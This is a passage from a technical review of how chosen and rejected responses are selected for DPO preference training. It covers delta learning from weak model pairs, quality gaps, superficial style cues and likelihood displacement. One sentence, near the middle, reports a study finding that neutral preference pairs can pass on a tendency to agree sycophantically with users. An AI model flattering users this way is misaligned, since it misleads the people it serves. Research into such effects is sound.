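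Mixing the model's own responses into the data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score more when the chosen responses were good. In that case, a 10% share raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4, and a 20% share did no better. When the chosen responses were poor, a 10% share raised it only from 25.8 to 27.7. TruthfulQA fell by about 2 points when the chosen responses were good.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) replaced UltraFeedback's chosen responses with the starting model's own best responses, as scored by a reward model. A policy trained on the new pairs won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained from the same starting model on the original pairs. A second round, with new responses from the improved policy, raised the win rate to 58.6%. The second round also added more training, so better pairs may not account for the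 whole increase.

### Learning from two weak models

Preference data can improve a model even when the chosen responses are not especially good. Geng and colleagues took the Tülu 3 prompts and had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o rated the new chosen responses 3.98 on average, compared with 4.44 for the original ones. The team trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which started out about as good as the 3B model, on the new pairs. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when trained on the original Tülu 3 data.

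Geng and colleagues explain this with the delta learning hypothesis, which is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than what it already produces. To illustrate how this could work, suppose a model's ability is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and a perfect model points in the ideal direction. Two weak teachers both point somewhat away from it, but one is closer. Moving a student model towards the better teacher and away from the worse one is then a step in the ideal direction plus some random error. Because the space has so many dimensions, that error rarely lines up with the student's own errors. Geng and colleagues prove for logistic regression that such steps will probably improve the student, as long as training stops before it learns the teachers' errors too.

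A further experiment used all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters. The trained model improved as the average quality gap between paired responses grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, but wider gaps made little difference. The quality of the chosen response mattered when it was well below the trained model's own level, but raising it above that level added little.

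Geng and colleagues' result seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen response matters more than the gap. Both groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO, so neither the starting model nor the training method explains the disagreement. One likely cause is the range of responses. UltraFeedback includes many from older models, so Pan and colleagues' lower tiers may fall below the trained model's level, where Geng and colleagues also find that quality matters. Pan and colleagues' gaps may also have been wide enough already. Another likely cause is the choice of benchmark. Changing the chosen response from low to best added only 1.1 points on GSM8K and helped far more on AlpacaEval 2, which is one of Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks.

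The Olmo developers discovered by accident that the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses matters. When they updated their judged dataset with a better judge and stronger response models, the results were no better than with the old data, and sometimes worse. *Olmo 3* suggests that nearly all the responses had become good, leaving little contrast between chosen and rejected. The developers then included responses from weaker models in every set of candidates and used the worst response in each set as the rejected one. With these changes, the new pairs gave clearly better results than the old ones.

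### What else separates two models

A large model and a small one differ in more than quality. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, Pan and colleagues show that DPO's best fit is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The formula uses only the ratio between the two models' probabilities, with no measure of quality. Suppose the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, and the models are otherwise identical. If the reference policy uses bullet points half the time, the formula multiplies the odds of bullet points by about 9 at $\beta = 1$, so that they appear in 90% of answers, and by about 5 billion at $\beta = 0.1$.

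Geng and colleagues deliberately used DPO to train Llama 3.2 3B on a superficial difference, preferring responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81, with nearly every word in its own heading. The result supports their claim that a model can learn beyond its examples, but it also shows how much DPO can amplify a superficial difference.

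The same formula gives one answer to how bad the rejected response should be. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some researchers recommend the largest possible gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and others the smallest. It derives an ideal distribution for the rejected responses when the chosen ones come from the reference policy. Under Bradley–Terry, this distribution is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)}$. In the first section's example, where the three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the rejected response should be A 78% of the time, B 17% and C 4%. Putting these probabilities into the formula gives exactly the intended policy, whereas rejecting A every time would exaggerate the margins. A developer can't sample from this distribution without knowing the reward, but the result shows that the widest gap isn't generally the right one.

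Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that superficial differences make pairs from two fixed models unreliable. If a trait appears in a share $p_w$ of chosen responses and $p_l$ of rejected ones, a rule that looks only at this trait picks the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_w - p_l|.$$

The figure for bullet points is 75%, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce it. Averages over a whole dataset can also hide the problem. If the large model uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in conversation, the overall difference may be zero, but a network that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt can still use both patterns.

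To test this, they took the prompts from the OLMo 2 preference data, which has judged responses from many models, and generated new responses with one large and one small model at a time. The table compares their results for a 1B model with Geng and colleagues' results for a 7B model from the same family. It shows the change in each benchmark score after DPO. (The two groups used slightly different versions of some tests.)

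| Trained model | Pairs | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | +5.0 | +7.7 | +4.7 | +7.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Judged, many models | +5.8 | +7.4 | +5.0 | +9.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Large over small, average of several pairs | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Judged, many models | +7.8 | +4.5 | +0.6 | +6.3 |

The responses in single-source pairs had superficial differences that were easy to find. When Qwen 3 4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the judged data. Two OLMo 2 models wrote answers of similar length, but a simple classifier could often use formatting alone to tell which model had answered a school mathematics problem, and it could do so perfectly for another pair of models. The policy learned to rank the single-source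 pairs correctly much more often than the judged ones, but it did not do better on benchmarks.

The absence of a judge probably doesn't explain why the two groups disagree. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their pairs, it preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9 instead of 63.4. The choice of generating models doesn't fully explain the disagreement either. Curci and colleagues included Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B, the pair used for Olmo 3, which also worked well for Melikidze and colleagues. But some of Curci and colleagues' other pairs, such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B, compare two responses that are both far better than a 1B model could write, and Geng and colleagues had trouble with similar pairs.

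The remaining possible explanations are the trained model and the training settings. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues and by Melikidze and colleagues, the clear successes came from training Allen Institute models with at least 7 billion parameters and no earlier preference training. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, because Melikidze and colleagues also count SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, among the method's successes. Apart from OLMo 2 1B, Curci and colleagues trained finished chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues also saw small gains with finished models. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family raised its average only from 63.9 to 64.3. Nobody seems to have trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on Curci and colleagues' pairs with their settings, which would be the obvious check.

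Adding more models helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drew each pair from two different tiers, still without a judge. Compared with single pairs, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen 2 1.5B, but didn't rise for Mistral 7B. All these gains were well below those from the judged data.

Other studies also suggest that a model learns more from these pairs than which answer is correct. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of answers to the same 3,500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, whether the chosen and rejected answers were right or wrong. Even preferring wrong answers to right ones helped slightly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests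 that neutral pairs also pass on an unwelcome tendency to agree with the user.

Model size can also be a poor guide to quality. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), the larger model gave the correct answer in only about two thirds of the reasoning pairs where exactly one answer was right. For agent tasks, the figure was 84.5% to 89.1%. In one case, training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search model's responses over a 3B search model's lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

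### Why the chosen response can become less likely

DPO trains on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can succeed by lowering both, as long as it lowers the rejected response's more. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability.

To see how it happens, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Each gradient points in the direction that would make its response more likely. For a single pair, a small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

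$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w^\top g_l \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_w^\top g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The first minus the second is $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, so the margin always grows. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_w^\top g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. This can happen only when the rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen response's and the two point in similar directions, as they do when the responses share most of their content.

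Suppose $g_w = (3, 1)$ and $g_l = (4, -1)$, where the first number represents what the responses share and the second what distinguishes them. The step $g_w - g_l = (-1, 2)$ changes the chosen response's log-probability by −1 and the rejected one's by −6, in units of the step size. The margin grows by 5, although both responses become less likely. If the two gradients were at right angles, the chosen response's log-probability would have risen by 10.

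Training on one pair can also interfere with training on another that contains similar responses. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response and a response similar to it became more likely, and the rejected one became less likely. When they took a step on a whole batch, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning, because making one pair's rejected response less likely can also make a similar chosen response in another pair less likely.

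Such a fall can be correct. In the first section's example, B beats A 73% of the time, but the intended policy gives B a slightly lower probability than the reference policy does, because C is better than both A and B. However, the lost probability can go to responses that nobody has compared. If both responses in a pair are better than what the model usually writes, lowering both probabilities can make the model worse.

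This may have happened in two of Geng and colleagues' 21 pairings, the only two that left the model worse than before training. In both, Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. Both responses were much better than Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own, the gap between them was small, and both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was teaching the model to avoid good behaviour. Since these pairs combine strong responses with a small gap, the experiment doesn't show which caused the decline.

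### Choosing pairs from 30 models

Melikidze and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of pairing rules. For each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they generated responses with 30 open models from 12 families, then used nine rules to choose one pair per prompt. Several rules used the disagreement among a group of small reward networks, retrained after each batch, as a measure of uncertainty. A large language model judged the chosen pairs. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset, once as a policy with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model, in percentage points, for eight of the rules. The policy column averages four benchmarks, and the reward model column is for RewardBench 2.

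| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best of four against a random one of the rest | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses that are both likely to be best | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
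| Likely best against likely worst | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

The four rules that select pairs with a wide gap in quality did far better than the others for training a policy. Pairing two responses that were both likely to be excellent barely helped, so a good chosen response isn't enough when the rejected one is nearly as good.

Varied pairs mattered more for training a reward model. Random pairs did almost as well as pairs chosen by most of the active rules, and the most uncertain pairs did slightly better. Pairs from the two fixed Qwen models did worst by a wide margin, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to their lack of variety. Curci and colleagues' results suggest more specifically that the reward model learned to recognise the larger Qwen model's style, which is little use for judging responses from other models.

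The Qwen pairs' lead in policy training also depends on AlpacaEval 2. Over the other three benchmarks, training on the Qwen pairs gained 7.7 points, compared with 8.3 for pairing the likely best response with the likely worst. The Qwen pairs did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. The active rules that seek a wide gap stayed among the best with both methods, but random pairs also did well when there were enough of them. Some of the benefit of a wide gap therefore seems specific to DPO.

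Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two active gap-seeking rules gave a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. The method reduces only the amount of judging, because it still generates 30 responses for every prompt. In these experiments, Melikidze and colleagues had the judge score every response in advance, so they estimated this reduction without achieving it.

These results differ greatly from those of Oh and colleagues, who found that choosing the pair with the largest predicted gap was usually no better than choosing at random. A plausible reason is that they drew all their candidates from the policy they were training, so even the widest gaps were probably modest. A pool of 30 models of very different sizes contains much wider gaps, and a random pair will often not have one.
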